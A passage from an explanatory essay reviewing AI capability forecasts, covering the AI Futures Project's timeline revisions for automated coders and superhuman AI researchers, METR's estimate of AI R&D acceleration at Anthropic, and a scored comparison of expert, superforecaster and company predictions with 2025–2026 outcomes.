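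Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called these "huge weaknesses" in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median values were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

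The starting value is hard to measure. An experiment by METR found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In a survey, Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of 4. A starting value of 1.2 moves the date to 2029, and a value of 4 moves it to autumn 2027.

All three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, because the same few people chose the inputs and each method extends the same short period of rapid growth.

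### Revisions in both directions

During 2025 the group's expected dates moved later. The slowdown was easy to see after GPT-5 appeared. According to commenters on *tdko's Shortform*, GPT-5 had an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes, while the *AI 2027* curve projected four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5 scored 75 per cent on a test of repairing real software, compared with the scenario's projection of 85 per cent by the end of August. One commenter called the horizon result strong evidence against the scenario's accelerating trend.

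In 2026 the dates moved earlier again. These are the medians for an Automated Coder:

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attributed the April change mainly to faster growth in horizons. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The required horizon, which is a personal judgement and not a measurement like the doubling time, therefore fell at the same time as the doubling time.

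The forecasts also have wide ranges around their medians, so it would take a great deal of evidence to prove one wrong. In August Lifland gave a 10 per cent chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10 per cent chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

The largest revision came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

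### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The main reason for the November revision was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better successors.

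METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this to a factor of 1.7 from AI alone, which put events about five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, the probability of a factor that high by November had been less than 4 per cent in their own model, even with Kokotajlo's settings.

The group then kept only the simulation runs that matched the new figure, and the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher became February 2027. This method keeps the structure of a model that had just failed a test and relies on its most extreme runs. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The group said its search for what had gone wrong was preliminary and had reached no strong conclusions.

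Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her result depends mostly on the acceleration compounding, and a single measured speed-up doesn't establish that each improvement will speed up the next one enough to keep the process going.

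Outsiders can't check the estimate well because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its own AI research and development. AI wrote most of the production code, but people still steered or contributed to about 88 per cent of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Google attributed its newest model's above-trend result to more compute and organizational investment. A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief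 credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The two statements may be compatible if AI helps with many steps of the work while slower steps, such as waiting for large experiments, still set the overall pace. Conditions may also differ between companies. OpenAI takes a middle position in *Research acceleration* (2026), where it says agents meaningfully speed up research but expects overall progress to grow more slowly than counts of code and experiments.

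### How the forecasts fared

Surveys of AI researchers are the broadest record of expert opinion. AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at leading conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median year for a 50 per cent chance was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. A shift of 13 years in about one year suggests that the earlier answers had little basis. The wording also mattered, as the median was 2116 when the 2023 survey asked instead about automating every occupation.

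Those dates are too distant to score, but one forecast from the December 2024 survey can already be scored. More than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution by its AI agents to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared this and many other forecasts with the outcomes. Some came from LEAP, a panel that regularly questions AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of forecasting geopolitical events). Todd joined the panel in August 2025, and his forecasts were higher than most. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a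 set of competitive programming problems.

| Forecast | Made by | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | most forecasters | 3 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
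| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 | superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027* | $38 billion | about $65 billion |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2025 | *AI 2027* | 4 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |

(The revenue figures are annual rates, based on recent income.)

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and Todd suggests that someone who had read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have done well. OpenAI, for example, aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and says it met that goal. The company defined the goal and measured the result itself, so this is a weaker test than a public benchmark. Its next target is an automated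 researcher in March 2028.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the previous year's faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old pace and the new. He also underrated small gains at low scores. On the scale of the Epoch formula, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is nearly as large as one from 10 to 20 per cent and more than three times as large as one from 10 to 12.

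Progress in mathematics surprised even people who followed the field closely. Todd had given AI only a 7 per cent chance of solving a problem of this kind by December 2027, because he expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted such a success, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

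Cotra made new forecasts on 14 January 2026. She wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that within weeks her software engineering forecasts seemed much too conservative.

*AI 2027* is harder to grade because it was too fast on some measures and too slow on others. By April 2026 models had still not reached the horizon it forecast for the end of 2025, but revenue had grown much faster than in the scenario. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues judged that events had moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*, up from the figure of about 65 per cent they used in April. The commenter who treated GPT-5's horizon as strong evidence against the accelerating trend gave too much weight to one model.

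Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on total output or employment by now. Yearly revenue of $100 billion is enormous for two young companies but only about 0.1% of world output. Anyone who had known the FrontierMath scores in advance and inferred rapid economic change from them would have been wrong.

### Which methods did best

Forecasters who assumed that measured ability would keep growing at the faster pace seen since 2024 were the most accurate. Those who averaged that pace with the slower earlier one did worse, as did those who relied on general caution about dramatic predictions. *METR time horizons*, written early in 2026, gave a sensible reason to expect a slowdown in 2026 or 2027: reinforcement learning would soon take up too much of the compute budget to keep growing so fast. Growth in time horizons had not slowed by November 2026.

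This record covers only about 18 months, and the questions were not independent. The success of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks raised scores in mathematics and programming, lengthened time horizons, and probably added to revenue. A forecaster who guessed correctly about that success would have looked skilled on nearly every question. One using the same method in 2021 would have been surprised when the MATH record jumped far above its trend within a year.

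The choice of questions also favours optimists. Forecasters need scorable outcomes, and the tasks that produce them are often those on which reinforcement learning works best. Few questions covered whether AI would choose good research directions or design useful experiments, where METR's results are much weaker.

Trend extrapolation will also miss the moment when a trend changes. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later after a slow year and earlier after a fast one. It was right to update on new evidence, but as a result each date mostly reflects the latest growth rate. Its forecast for 2027 depends on AI research itself speeding up, and almost none of the forecasts scored so far tested that.
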